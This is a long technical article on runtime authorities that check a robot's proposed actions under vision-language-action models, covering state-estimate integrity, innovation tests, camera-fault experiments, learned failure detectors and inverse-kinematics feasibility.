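# What evidence a robot's action needs before it is allowed: state, feasibility, space, hardware, fallback and audit records

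## Why is checking the instruction not enough?

A runtime authority is a software layer in a robot that decides whether a proposed action may go ahead before the robot moves. Interest in the idea has grown as learned models have taken over the control of robots. Older industrial arms repeat motions that an engineer programmed and tested in advance. A robot that runs on a learned model works out each motion on the spot from its camera images and a person's request, so nobody has tested that exact motion before.

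A semantic policy check is one way to keep a robot safe. It rejects any instruction or plan that is harmful, forbidden or off task. It will stop an order to hit somebody, but not a harmless-sounding order that ends in a collision, because the danger then comes from the surroundings, the machine or the rules of the place.

### From pictures and words to motion

The learned models discussed here are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and an instruction into motion commands. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a common earlier arrangement in which a language model only planned. Engineers supplied a library of skills, such as moving to a location or grabbing an object, and the language model turned a request for a bottle of water from the kitchen into a list of calls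 to those skills. A VLA model needs no such library. Developers take a model that already handles images and text and train it further on recordings of robots at work, until it produces the motion commands itself.

There are two main designs. RT-2 and OpenVLA output motion as a series of tokens, the units in which a language model produces text. Engineers divide the range of each motion variable, such as how far the gripper travels forward, into small steps and give each step a token. A decoder then converts the model's tokens back into numbers for the motors. The π series of models keeps the pretrained network that processes images and text, and adds a separate "action expert" that outputs continuous commands directly. Models of both kinds may issue an action chunk, a short sequence of commands, at once, so one observation of the scene can commit the robot to several movements.

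Either way, the output is a set of numbers that specify where to move but not whether the floor there is clear.

### A harmless order and an old map

Suppose a warehouse robot receives the order "move to the target pallet". The semantic policy check correctly passes it. But the robot's state estimate, its computed picture of its position and surroundings, is based on a map from the start of the shift, and somebody has since left a crate in the aisle. The map still shows free floor, so the model proposes a straight path. The wheels follow it accurately, and the robot drives into the crate without any component reporting an error.

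A better semantic check would not have helped, because the instruction contains no information about the crate and was safe an hour earlier. A check on the motion might not have helped either. A collision checker using the old map would also have passed the path, because that map showed the floor as free.

Checks on motion can also miss dangers. Kim and colleagues point out that a physical safety filter cannot detect when the context makes handing over a knife dangerous, while a system that reasons about meaning lacks the real-time enforcement to prevent a collision. They also give the example of a robot arm putting a soft toy on a hot stove, which it can do without exceeding any joint or force limit.

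Kim and colleagues grant that training a model to be cautious improves its typical behaviour. But they object that training alone leaves no boundary at run time that the model cannot bypass, so when a well-trained model makes a mistake in a new situation, nothing stops the robot from acting on it.

### Where the authority sits

Their own proposal puts two layers around the robot's software. A monitoring layer estimates risk from perception, planning and control information. An intervention layer acts on those estimates at two gates. The decision gate screens plans and sends rejected ones back for replanning, and the action gate checks control commands just before they reach the motors. A VLA model that goes straight from images to commands may never produce a plan that the decision gate can read, which would leave more of the checking to the action gate.

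*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) also places a "runtime governance layer" between what an agent intends and what the machine carries out. Besides allowing or blocking an action, the layer sets the conditions under which the action may proceed and the monitoring that stays active during execution. It handles human approval, interruption, recovery and logging as well.

The robotics forum post *A runtime that sits between an LLM and physical actuation* describes a small working example. The developer ran one runtime on a mobile robot, a television and a robot vacuum cleaner, with four or five different language models. The model proposes an action, a deterministic layer compares it with the device's declared capabilities, and the device's own safety function runs underneath, independent of the model. The capability check alone would allow the pallet run, because driving down an aisle is well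 within a mobile robot's declared capabilities. Only the device's own safety function would then be left to deal with the crate.

All of these designs keep the check outside the model, mainly because whatever corrupts the proposal should not also corrupt the check. The separation also lets an operator replace the model and keep the checks.

### Or's review and the authorisation event

The fullest account of the evidence such a layer needs is a literature review that Barak Or published in May 2026. It lists six kinds of evidence that physical action requires beyond a semantic check: state validity, physical feasibility, spatial constraints, hardware limits, fallback behaviour and audit records. The review covers eleven bodies of research, including VLA models, simulators, safety filters and work on uncertainty, and sorts the sources by the part of the decision each informs. It concludes that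 none of these fields supplies all of this evidence. Control theory mostly assumes that the state estimate is right, guardrails for language models leave out geometry and timing, and papers on robot models report how often tasks succeed.

This review includes no experiments. It did not build or test an authority, and it introduced no benchmark. Its sources were a curated selection that was not presented as exhaustive, so it may have missed work that would fill the gap it reports in the literature.

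Or also has a stake in the answer, as founder and chief executive of a company called STATE16. It is unclear what the company sells. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and papers, STATE16 gives its field only as "Physical AI" and lists no products, just the review (*Silent Failures in Physical AI*) and a companion paper. In a post on the same site, under the account name barakor, Or describes the company's subject as "runtime integrity", which means detecting physically impossible model outputs before a robot executes them. So the company works on one part of the layer that its founder finds missing. That is a reason to read the review's claim of a gap with some care, but hardly a reason to dismiss it, because Kim and colleagues, who work at two universities, Amazon and NVIDIA, had argued for something similar three months earlier.

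The real-world cases in the review support closer supervision of autonomous machines in general more than a check on state evidence in particular. They include the 2018 Tempe crash of an Uber test car, California's 2023 suspension of Cruise's driverless permits and a recall of about two million Teslas the same year. By the review's own account, none of these vehicles ran on a VLA model. The official findings concerned poor oversight, misrepresented safety information and controls that did too little to prevent misuse.

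The most useful thing in the review is probably its unit of analysis, the authorisation event: one proposed action together with everything that bears on the decision about it. Or writes *a* for the action, *s* for the state estimate, *C* for the set of active constraints, *ρ* for the decision and *ξ* for the record of the whole. With *e* for the evidence and *f* for the fallback, the event is

ξ = (a, s, C, e, ρ, f)

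For the run to the pallet the entries would be as follows.

- *a*, the proposed action: a straight run down the aisle at a given speed.
- *s*, the state estimate: the robot's position, and a map on which the aisle is empty.
- *C*, the active constraints: no contact with objects, the speed limit for the aisle, any closed zones.
- *e*, the evidence: the age of the map, the health of the sensors, any mismatch between the map and the latest scan.
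- *ρ*, the decision: authorise, modify, block, fall back or escalate to a human.
- *f*, the fallback: stop, scan the aisle again and plan a new route.

A conventional collision check uses *a*, *s* and *C*, and the run passes on those three. The problem, an hour-old map, appears only in *e*, which is why separating *e* from *s* matters here. Or's rule requires every check to pass, so this entry alone is enough to withhold authorisation.

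The companion paper, *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026), treats a rejection as a decision about one proposal at one time. A rejection does not imply that the model is bad, that no feasible action exists or that the task has to end. The robot may well reach the pallet by another aisle a minute later.

### What a model's confidence measures

A VLA model that writes motion tokens also assigns each token a probability, but a high probability does not show that the action is safe. The model computes the probability of an action given its observation and its instruction, p(a | o, ℓ). Suppose the model receives the same camera image, the same map and the same order in two warehouses, but one of them has a crate beyond the camera's view. The model proposes the same run with the same probability in both, although the run ends in a collision in the warehouse with the crate.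 No function of *o* and *ℓ* can distinguish the two cases, because *o* and *ℓ* are the same in both.

A second program with authority over the robot's actions can judge them no better than the model can if it reads only the same map and image. It needs evidence the model did not use, such as a fresh scan or the date of the map, or, failing that, a rule for refusing actions when the evidence is too weak.

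Even when the picture contains everything relevant, the probability measures how strongly the model prefers its chosen tokens to others, not whether the action will succeed. *CalVLA* (2026) describes a mismatch in training, where a model learns to imitate demonstrated actions but does not learn whether its own behaviour will succeed. There is also no single obvious number to use. If a model gives each of seven tokens a probability of 0.95, the average is 0.95, but the probability of the whole action is 0.95⁷, or about 0.70. In the companion paper, Or similarly notes that a trajectory predictor can be accurate on average and still output a trajectory that requires more acceleration than the machine can produce.

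Researchers can repair part of this by calibration. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) defines a perfectly calibrated policy as one for which

P(success | reported confidence = c) = c

for every value of c. Of all the trials on which the robot reports 80% confidence, it should complete 80%. The paper found miscalibration in practice and offers two light remedies, combining the confidence from several prompts and rescaling the raw scores separately for each part of the action.

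Suppose the remedies worked perfectly and an unseen crate blocked the aisle on two runs in every hundred. A calibrated robot would report 98% confidence on every run, including the two on which it crashes. That figure is correct across the hundred runs, but it does not show which two will end in a collision. Success also doesn't guarantee safety, because a robot can clip a rack on its way and still complete its task by reaching the pallet.

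Other work tries to make the confidence signal more informative. *VLAConf* (2026) derives it from the model's internal features instead of its token probabilities, which extends the method to models with continuous output. *CalVLA* trains the policy on the outcomes of its attempts, so that confidence is higher in successful attempts than in failed attempts at the same task when a similar share of each attempt's time has passed. Separating successes from failures in this way is called discrimination, and it is a different property from calibration. The robot that always reports 98% is perfectly calibrated but does not discriminate at all. Better discrimination would make low confidence a more useful warning, but *CalVLA* states that it does not establish the benefit of intervening in response. In all three papers, confidence is still a prediction of task success.

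Confidence seems useful as one input among several, mainly as a reason to check again when it is low. The review accepts that the case for a separate authority would weaken if tests showed that confidence, semantic guardrails or low-level filters alone could reliably prevent failures across different robots and sites.

### Silent failure

Or calls what happened in the aisle a silent failure, meaning that the system keeps running normally while it authorises an action that is invalid or lacks sufficient evidence. An ordinary fault produces a visible sign, such as a program crash, a disconnected sensor or an error from a controller. An old map is only one possible cause of silent failure. Sensors can drift, shelves can block the view of people, a new site can differ from the training data, and a model may classify a surface as usable when it is not.

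Variants of the same run make the definition easier to judge. If the range sensor had disconnected and the robot had stopped with an error message, the fault would not have been silent. If the authority had refused a well-supported, safe run, that would have been a false block, which wastes time but causes no damage. The case is harder if the map is fresh and the aisle is clear, but a crate falls from a shelf just after approval. With hindsight the run was invalid, although it was valid and well supported when the authority approved it. Anyone applying the definition therefore has to choose whether to judge the run as of the decision or in hindsight. Judging it as of the decision seems fairer, since no authority can use evidence that does not exist yet.

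A run can also be a silent failure under the second half of the definition even if the robot arrives safely. For example, the map may be an hour old and unchecked, but the authority approves the action and the aisle happens to be empty.

There are two reasons to count lucky runs as failures. First, the authority has to decide before the outcome exists. A lucky run and a collision are the same decision on the same evidence, so it makes little sense to call one sound and the other a failure. Second, counting lucky runs reveals a problem sooner. Suppose the old map is wrong about one run in fifty. A site that counts only collisions has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing none in fifty runs, and may conclude that nothing is wrong. If it counted approvals on insufficient evidence instead, it would have fifty cases to examine.

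Under this definition, somebody must decide how much evidence is sufficient, and Or leaves those thresholds to each domain. If the threshold is strict enough, nearly every run counts as a silent failure. It would therefore be sensible to report the two halves of the definition separately, so that a much larger count of lucky escapes does not hide the collisions. The definition also fits poorly with the review's own metrics, which sort actions only by whether they were valid. If the authority had refused the lucky run, the refusal would have avoided a silent failure but counted as a false block.

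### Six kinds of evidence, or seven

The review lists the kinds of evidence twice, and the lists do not match. Besides the six kinds already given, it has a seven-part table that adds semantic validity and temporal validity and places hardware limits under physical feasibility.

| Kind of evidence | What it should establish | List of six | Table of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic validity | The instruction and the plan are harmless, permitted and on task. | No | Yes |
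| State validity | The state estimate is reliable enough for this particular action. | Yes | Yes |
| Physical feasibility | The robot's geometry and the laws of motion allow the action without collision or overload. | Yes | Yes |
| Spatial constraints | The action respects the rules on where the robot may be, how fast it may move there and how near to people. | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware limits | The motors, battery and other parts can bear the action in their present condition. | Yes | Under physical feasibility |
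| Temporal validity | The evidence is still fresh, and the decision arrives before the robot commits to the motion. | No | Yes |
| Fallback | The robot has something safe to do if the authority refuses. | Yes | Yes |
| Audit record | Somebody can later reconstruct what the authority decided and why. | Yes | Yes |

The differences are mostly a matter of purpose. The list of six appears in a passage about what guardrails for language models leave out, so it doesn't need to mention the semantic check they already perform. Hardware limits can reasonably be listed separately or under feasibility. One reason to separate them is that a robot's battery charge and motor temperature change during the day, while its geometry does not. Time also matters for several of the other entries. The age of a map affects state validity, a correct refusal is useless if it comes too late, and the audit record has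 to include the times of both the map and the refusal.

Fallback and the audit record are evidence in a looser sense than the rest, because neither can show that the run to the pallet is safe. A fallback determines what happens if the action is refused, and an audit record lets an investigator find out afterwards that the map was an hour old.

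## Is the robot's picture of the world good enough to act on?

The old map in the warehouse at least had a date on it. Most errors in a state estimate leave no such trace. If x is the robot's true position and x̂ is its estimate, the error is

e = x − x̂

and a working robot has no access to x. If it had, it would not need an estimate. Engineers can measure the error in a test hall with an external tracking system and average it over many runs, but that average does not give the error at the moment when a robot proposes to drive down an aisle.

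Yan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation*, separate this unknown error from what an estimator can report about it, such as a standard deviation or a radius that should contain the error 95% of the time. A runtime authority can base its decision only on what the estimator reports.

### Alert limits and protection levels

The most developed rules for acting on such reports come from aviation, where an aircraft on a precision approach depends continuously on a position estimate that it cannot compare with its true position. These rules use four quantities.

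- The alert limit is the largest position error that the operation can tolerate.
- The protection level is a bound on the error, computed during the operation, that the true error should exceed only with a very small stated probability.
- The time to alert is the longest permitted delay between the error passing the alert limit and an effective warning.
- The integrity risk is the probability that the error passes the alert limit while the system still reports its position as usable and no warning arrives in time.

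The system may use its position as long as the protection level stays below the alert limit. *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (Saleh, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) lists values proposed for road vehicles. For a mid-size car on a freeway, the sideways alert limit is 0.72 m, with a permitted failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. For locating pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, the alert limit is 0.4 m and the time to alert is one second.

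Suppose the warehouse robot has 0.40 m of clearance on each side of the aisle, and its engineers reserve 0.10 m of that for steering error, which leaves a sideways alert limit of 0.30 m. The site accepts one chance in ten million that the error exceeds the protection level, so for a normally distributed error the protection level is 5.33 standard deviations. If the estimated standard deviation is 0.05 m, the protection level is 5.33 × 0.05, or 0.27 m, and the run may go ahead. If it is 0.07 m, the protection level is 0.37 m and the authority refuses the run. The true error is below 0.15 m more than 95% of the time in both cases, but in the second case the risk of a rare, large error is too high.

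The time to alert matters because the robot keeps moving. At 1.5 m/s it covers 1.5 m during a one-second delay, so a slower robot can tolerate a longer delay. The period over which the site counts risk also matters. An authority that decides ten times a second makes 288,000 decisions in an eight-hour shift, so a risk of one in ten million per decision could add up to almost 3% per shift. The real figure would be lower because one lasting error affects many decisions in a row, but Yan and colleagues are right to insist on counting risk at a single moment separately from risk over a whole operation.

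### Integrity and credibility

The approval at 0.27 m depends on the reported standard deviation of 0.05 m being correct. Suppose the robot averages two position fixes, each with a standard deviation of 0.07 m. If their errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of 0.05 m. If both fixes come from matching laser scans to the same distorted map, they may share the whole error, and averaging doesn't reduce it. In that case, the estimator still reports 0.05 m and the authority still approves, but the chance of an error beyond the alert limit is about 18 in a million instead of two in a billion.

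Yan and colleagues call a reported uncertainty credible if the evidence and model behind it justify it. An operation has integrity if the risk of somebody using a dangerously wrong position without warning stays within its limit. The paper gives three hypothetical cases to show that one can hold without the other.

In one case, the position error grows, but the estimator increases its reported uncertainty to match, and the system withdraws the position in time to prevent dangerous use. The position is inaccurate, but the reported uncertainty is credible. In a second case, the current error is small, but the estimator ignores a dependence between sensors, so its reported uncertainty is systematically too small. In a third, a large error occurs without a warning. This calls for an investigation but does not prove that the model was wrong, because a permitted risk above zero means that such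 events will sometimes happen.

The third case is useful when judging an authority after an accident. A single collision and a year without collisions are both weak evidence about a risk of one in ten million. Engineers can more often examine credibility, by comparing reported uncertainty with measured error wherever they have a trustworthy reference.

Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical LiDAR-Inertial Odometry With On-Manifold Deterministic Protection Level*, argue that the protection levels of ordinary robot navigation systems are usually overconfident. These systems tend to assume that sensor noise is normally distributed with a very small spread, and they match each new laser scan to the local map without allowing for drift in the map.

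Integrity in this form also concerns only the robot's own position. The robot in the pallet example was wrong about the crate, even though it may have known its own position to the centimetre. To find that mistake, it has to compare the map with new information.

### Comparing new measurements with expected ones

An estimator can predict what each sensor should read next. Engineers call the difference between the actual reading z and the predicted reading ẑ the innovation, ν = z − ẑ. The estimator also predicts how large this difference should typically be, as a covariance matrix S that combines sensor noise with uncertainty about the state. The normalised innovation squared is

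NIS = νᵀ S⁻¹ ν

For a single reading, the normalized innovation squared is the difference between the reading and the estimator's prediction, divided by that difference's expected standard deviation, then squared. If the estimator's models are right and the errors are normal, this value follows a chi-squared distribution and exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time.

Suppose the estimator predicts that the end of a rack is 4.00 m away, with a standard deviation of 0.05 m. A laser reading of 4.08 m gives (0.08/0.05)², or 2.56, which passes the test. A reading of 4.12 m gives 5.76, which fails. In the aisle with the crate, the map implies that the first surface ahead is 8 m away, but the laser returns 5 m. The result is 3,600, which no plausible noise can explain. Either the map or the sensor is wrong. The test does not show which, but its result is enough reason for the authority to withhold approval.

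A 5% threshold is too sensitive for a robot that tests ten readings a second, because it would produce a false alarm every two seconds on average. Engineers can instead add up the results of twenty readings. Healthy readings should total about 20, and they exceed 31.4 only 5% of the time. This adds a two-second delay. Engineers can also set a stricter threshold for single readings. A threshold of about 24 gives one false alarm in a million readings and still detects the crate easily, but it would miss a modest error in the map.

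Yan and colleagues list innovation tests as the online option when the true state is unavailable. These tests check whether sensor readings agree with the estimator's predictions, which is weaker than checking whether the estimate is correct. If the crate is out of the laser's view, there is no reading to compare. If the position fix and the map share an error, they still agree with each other. Slow drift is also hard to catch, because the estimator follows the drifting sensor and the difference between prediction and reading stays small.

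### Checking every state the robot might be in

An authority still has to turn uncertainty into a decision about one proposed action. A cautious rule is to test the action in every state that the robot might plausibly be in. Let U be the set of those states, and write each constraint as a function g that is zero or negative when the constraint holds. The rule is then

allow *a* only if gᵢ(s, *a*) ≤ 0 for every constraint i and every state s in U

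Suppose the robot estimates that a parked cart is 2.50 m ahead. It proposes to drive 2.00 m towards the cart, and the rules require a gap of at least 0.30 m at the end. On the best estimate, the gap would be 0.50 m. If the estimated distance could be wrong by 0.15 m either way, the smallest possible gap is 0.35 m and the authority allows the move. If it could be wrong by 0.25 m, the set of possible distances is larger, so the smallest possible gap falls to 0.25 m and the authority refuses the same move.

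The robot can also use the calculation to decide how to respond to a refusal. It could shorten the move to 1.90 m, which would pass even with the larger set, or make the original move after a new scan had reduced the uncertainty below 0.20 m. If somebody could push the cart towards the robot at 0.5 m/s, waiting makes matters worse, because the set grows by 5 cm for every tenth of a second since the last scan. The same arithmetic applies to a position error near the edge of a closed zone.

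A normal distribution has no outer edge, so an engineer who uses one must cut it off somewhere, such as at the region that holds 99.9% of the probability. Zhu and colleagues avoid the cut-off by assuming that every sensor error stays within a known bound, with no assumption about its distribution. Their estimator then tracks an ellipsoid that must contain the robot's true position and orientation. The ellipsoid grows as the robot moves and shrinks with each laser scan, because the true state must lie in both the predicted ellipsoid and the one the scan allows. Where the surroundings give too little information in some direction, as a long bare wall might, the estimator keeps the predicted bound in that direction instead of using the scan. In experiments on several robots, the ellipsoids always contained the true position.

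That result and the worst-case check are both valid only while the assumed bounds hold. If U is built from the hour-old map, it contains many slightly different robot positions but no crate, so the straight run passes in every state. Adding a possible crate in every spot the robot cannot currently see would fix this, but the robot could then hardly ever move through a busy warehouse. The check is strict only about the states in U, so whoever defines U has to make the hard judgement about which states to include.

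### When a camera goes black or freezes

A vision-language-action (VLA) model makes it harder to judge the robot's picture of the world because it turns images into commands without reporting a position, a covariance or a set of possible states. One way to test how much a bad picture affects the robot's actions is to deliberately corrupt the camera images.

Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, did this with two VLA models, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T, mostly on a simulated robot arm doing tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. The arm had one camera viewing the whole scene and another on its wrist. They corrupted one of the two, either from the start of an episode or after the gripper had closed. The model then received either an entirely black image (a blackout) or a repeat of the image from the moment the fault began (a freeze). The researchers also trained each model with and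 without proprioception, data on the robot's current position and posture.

The table gives the results for π0.5 with proprioception and a wrist-camera fault from the start. Each condition has 150 episodes, all from one group of tasks.

| Outcome | Normal camera | Blackout | Freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 95.3% | 21.3% | 0.0% |
| Robot moved another object by more than 2 cm | 2.0% | 5.3% | 42.7% |
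| Force above 100 N for at least five time steps | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.0% |
| A joint exceeded its speed limit | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |

Success under blackout was lower, at 13.1%, when the researchers pooled three groups of tasks. Both faults make tasks fail, but their physical consequences are very different, and a robot that fails by pushing hard against things is much worse than one that fails by missing its target. A frozen image probably leads to hard pushing because it keeps showing the gripper short of its target, so the model keeps commanding an approach after the arm has arrived.

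The timing matters most for a runtime authority. Suh and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the direction of the commanded motion with the direction under a normal camera. A value of 1 means the directions are identical, and 0 means they are at right angles. With the wrist camera frozen, the median for π0.5 was 1.00 over the first 20 steps and −0.10 over steps 50 to 79. The simulation ran at 20 steps a second, so the commands looked normal for the first second and had almost no relation to the normal direction by about the third. An authority that inspected only the commands would have had little reason to block them until the robot was already going wrong.

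Checking the camera's images would be quicker. A black image is easy to recognise. A real camera also has some noise, so two images that match in every pixel are a strong sign of a freeze, even if the software has given the second a new timestamp. An authority could raise an alarm within a few frames, before the commands drift. Slightly delayed images are harder to detect because each one differs from the last.

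Suh and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a real WidowX arm, running ten trials per condition of a task that required putting a block in a bowl. It succeeded in all ten trials with normal cameras, nine with the scene camera black, five with it frozen, and none with either wrist-camera fault. In two of the nine successes with the scene camera black, the arm touched something it should not have, so the success count again left out some unwanted contact.

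The real arm did far better with a black scene camera than the simulated arm, which completed 23.3% of its tasks under the same fault. The tasks differed, so this doesn't necessarily mean that simulation exaggerates the danger. With the wrist camera black, the real arm failed all ten trials, while the simulated arm succeeded 21.3% of the time. That gap could be chance, because a robot with a true success rate of 21.3% would fail ten times in a row about 9% of the time. Freezing pushed the joints closer to their limits in simulation but did not do so consistently on the real arm. This may be partly because the real controller clipped large steps and held the joints inside their limits.

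Proprioception gave the robot a second source of information, but it did not always help when the wrist camera failed. When the camera went black, π0.5 dropped its object in 4.0% of episodes with proprioception and 28.7% without it. When the camera froze, however, the model with proprioception touched the wrong objects in 19.5% of steps, compared with 12.6% for the model without it.

Making the model more tolerant of faults also had mixed effects. When the researchers replaced the faulty scene camera's internal features with an average from normal training images, success under blackout rose from 22.7% to 64.7%, but disturbance of other objects rose from 6.7% to 13.3%. A model that continues with a missing camera completes more tasks but has more opportunity to knock things over, which is a reason to leave the authority to decide whether it should continue.

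### How accurate is accurate enough?

The same fault did much less damage later in the task. When the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed, π0.5 still completed 77.3% of episodes under blackout and 69.3% under freezing. Some of those episodes were nearly over by then, but carrying an object to a plate also depends less on the wrist view than finding and grasping it does. In a separate test, the researchers removed only the objects from the wrist image and left the scene image unchanged, and success fell to 2.7%. Removing the gripper's fingers from the scene image made no difference. An authority therefore has to determine which parts of the state estimate the proposed action uses, and how precisely, rather than judge the whole estimate "valid" or "invalid".

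In *Alpha*, Joy (2026) describes a case where a wrong estimate did no harm. A simulated arm had to pick up a block, and the experiment gave the planner data that were half a second old. The block had been settling onto the table during that time, so the old data placed it 2.5 cm too high. The gripper opened to 8 cm and tolerated an error of about 3.5 cm. The arm completed all 15 episodes with a language model as planner and all 15 with a scripted planner.

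The 30 runs all repeated one easy case. Joy had meant to test delays of up to 1.5 seconds, but the simulation kept only half a second of history, so every run had the same delay and the same 2.5 cm error. Comparing the error with the task's tolerance is still the right approach, because the same data would have been useless for putting a peg in a hole with 2 mm to spare.

The speed of the object matters as much as the age of the data. A block on a conveyor belt moving at 10 cm/s travels 5 cm in half a second, which exceeds the gripper's tolerance of 3.5 cm. Dividing the tolerance by the speed gives the maximum age of data the grasp can use, here 0.35 seconds. If the block has come to rest and nobody has touched it, data several seconds old may be fine. An authority that rejected all data older than 0.2 seconds, for example, would wrongly reject many actions on a still table and might still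 accept data too old for a fast belt. How long an approval should last also depends on the action, for the same reason.

### Learned failure detectors

These checks require someone to specify what the sensors should read and how much error each action tolerates. Learned failure detectors are designed to work without those specifications. A typical one, SAFE, is a small neural network that takes a VLA model's internal features as input at each step and outputs a score for how likely the run is to fail. The authority then needs a threshold score above which it raises an alarm.

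Conformal prediction sets such a threshold from runs that played no part in training the detector. Suppose an engineer has 19 successful runs of this kind and notes the highest score in each. The threshold is the second-highest of those 19 peaks. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, and only the top two places lie above the threshold. The chance of a false alarm is therefore 2 in 20, or 10%. For n runs and a permitted false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the peak at rank

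⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

counted from the lowest, where the brackets mean rounding up. Many detectors use a version whose threshold varies during the run, since normal scores may rise and fall as a task proceeds.

This method is attractive because it requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed, but it bounds only false alarms. A detector that always outputs zero would meet any such bound because it never raises an alarm, yet it would miss every failure. For a runtime authority, this means the method limits false blocks but not silent failures.

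A tight bound also requires many runs. With 14 successful runs, the lowest false-alarm rate the method can certify is one in fifteen. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) started with 14 runs to calibrate a detector on a real robot running π0, then added runs under altered conditions.

### When the site differs from the calibration runs

The argument about the 20 places fails if the new run differs systematically from the other 19. Suppose the engineer recorded the 19 runs in daylight and the robot now works at night. If poor light raises every score, far more than 10% of good runs will trigger an alarm. If the detector outputs low scores for images unlike any in its training data, failures may not trigger an alarm. The calibration data doesn't show which of these will happen, and a VLA model is also most likely to fail in unfamiliar conditions.

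SAFECAST tries to narrow the gap by adding runs under altered conditions, both when training the detector and when setting its threshold. Rajaprakash and colleagues put distracting objects in the scene and reworded the instructions, then ran the robot again. They scored detectors by F1, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of failures that raised an alarm, and averaged the scores over nine threshold settings.

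| Robot model and setting | Always predict failure | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real robot | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST beats SAFE in every row, but on the real robot with π0 it scores well below a rule that always predicts failure. That rule would be useless in practice because it would never let the robot work, and F1 does not count good runs correctly left alone. Averaging over nine thresholds also lowers the detectors' scores, since some of those thresholds suit the robot badly. Even so, 0.54 is a weak result for a detector someone would rely on. The paper states that its method does not restore the formal guarantee under arbitrary changes in conditions, and performance may still drop when a change is unlike those in the added runs.

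### Detectors that do not need examples of failure

Collecting failures on a real robot is expensive and sometimes dangerous. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines two detectors that need no examples of failure. The first measures how far the model's internal features are from those in its training data. Its formula has the same form as the innovation test, with the average training features in place of the predicted reading. The second compares successive action chunks where they overlap in time. If the model now plans a quite different path for the same period than it did a moment ago, something may be wrong. The system raises an alarm when either score passes its threshold.

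The team tested it on six real tasks with two VLA models and about 80 runs each. The area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.63 for π0.5 on a task with cups to 1.00 for a smaller model, X-VLA, on a kitchen task. In LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark with altered conditions, the averages were 0.94 for X-VLA and 0.72 for π0.5. The checks added only 1 to 2% to the time for each decision, while competing methods that sample many possible actions were too slow to run live.

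Seligmann and colleagues say the system can miss failures in which both features and actions stay consistent, such as a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction. A frozen camera would probably also be hard to detect, at least at first, because the frozen image looks ordinary and the early commands are normal. The system has no formal guarantee, and its developers advise against relying on it alone around people.

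Signals from the robot's actions can even mislead a failure detector. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) first trained a detector only on signs such as inconsistent action chunks and unusually large motions. On unfamiliar tasks with π0, it scored a moment of failure higher than a normal moment only 31% of the time, worse than guessing. π0 often fails by repeating the same unsuccessful grasp, and those repetitions are very consistent.

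SAFE treats every moment of a failed run as a failure, including the early part when the robot was doing fine. In FailureSpot, Ma and colleagues therefore had people mark when each failure began, but only for the 15% of training runs about which the detector was least certain. On unfamiliar simulated tasks with π0, the full method ranked a failing moment above a normal one 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the better version of SAFE. With OpenVLA, it brought no improvement on unfamiliar tasks.

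At its most accurate threshold, FailureSpot raised its alarms slightly before the point when people, on average, judged that the failure had begun. That would leave time to intervene, but the researchers picked this threshold using the test results, and a working site would have to choose one beforehand.

All of these detectors score the robot's present situation or its current plan. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) also predicts what the camera's image features will look like after the proposed action, and scores that prediction too. This is closer to the question an authority has to answer, because two actions from the same state can get different scores. With OpenVLA on ten simulated tasks, ReAP raised its first alarm about a third of the way through a failed run on average, counting a missed failure as an alarm at the end. FIPER, a rival method, took until 81% of the way through,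 but it separated failed runs from successful ones slightly better, with a balanced accuracy of 81% against 77%. ReAP's prediction still starts from the current image, so it would also miss a crate outside the camera's view.

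## Can the robot physically carry out the action?

A robot can have accurate information about the world and still be unable to carry out an action. For example, an arm may have the exact position of a box on a shelf but lack the reach to grasp it, the torque to lift it or the room to swing its elbow past the shelf's edge. *PhysReflect-VLA* (2026) notes that most VLA models generate actions from learned correlations, without explicitly evaluating whether the motion is physically admissible. The runtime authority therefore has to do that evaluation.

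Most of this work is geometry and mechanics that engineers have used for decades. An authority can start with the checks that need the least computation and stop at the first failure, since it doesn't need to compute the torque for a pose the arm cannot reach.

### Reaching the pose

Many VLA models specify where the gripper should go, but an arm moves by turning its joints. Forward kinematics computes the gripper's pose (its position and orientation) from the joint angles. *Robotic Manipulation* (Tedrake, 2020) does this by combining the transforms across each joint from the base to the gripper, which always gives exactly one pose. Inverse kinematics computes joint angles from a desired pose, and it may have no solution, several or infinitely many.

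The University of Illinois' *Chapter 6. Inverse Kinematics* works through an arm with two links that moves in a plane. If the links have lengths L₁ and L₂ and the target is at distance d from the shoulder, the elbow angle q₂ must satisfy

cos q₂ = (d² − L₁² − L₂²) / (2L₁L₂)

A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so any other value means the arm cannot reach the target. Suppose the links are 0.5 m and 0.4 m long. A target at 0.70 m gives a cosine of 0.2, which corresponds to an elbow angle of 78° in either direction, "elbow up" or "elbow down". A target at 0.95 m gives 1.23 and is out of reach. A target at 0.05 m gives −1.02 and is too close, because links of unequal length cannot fold the gripper back to the shoulder.

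The formula leaves out the elbow's range of movement, collisions between parts of the arm, and obstacles, so the authority has to test each solution against those separately. It also has to test the solution that the arm's controller will use. Otherwise, it could approve a collision-free elbow-up posture and the controller could still move the arm elbow-down into a shelf.

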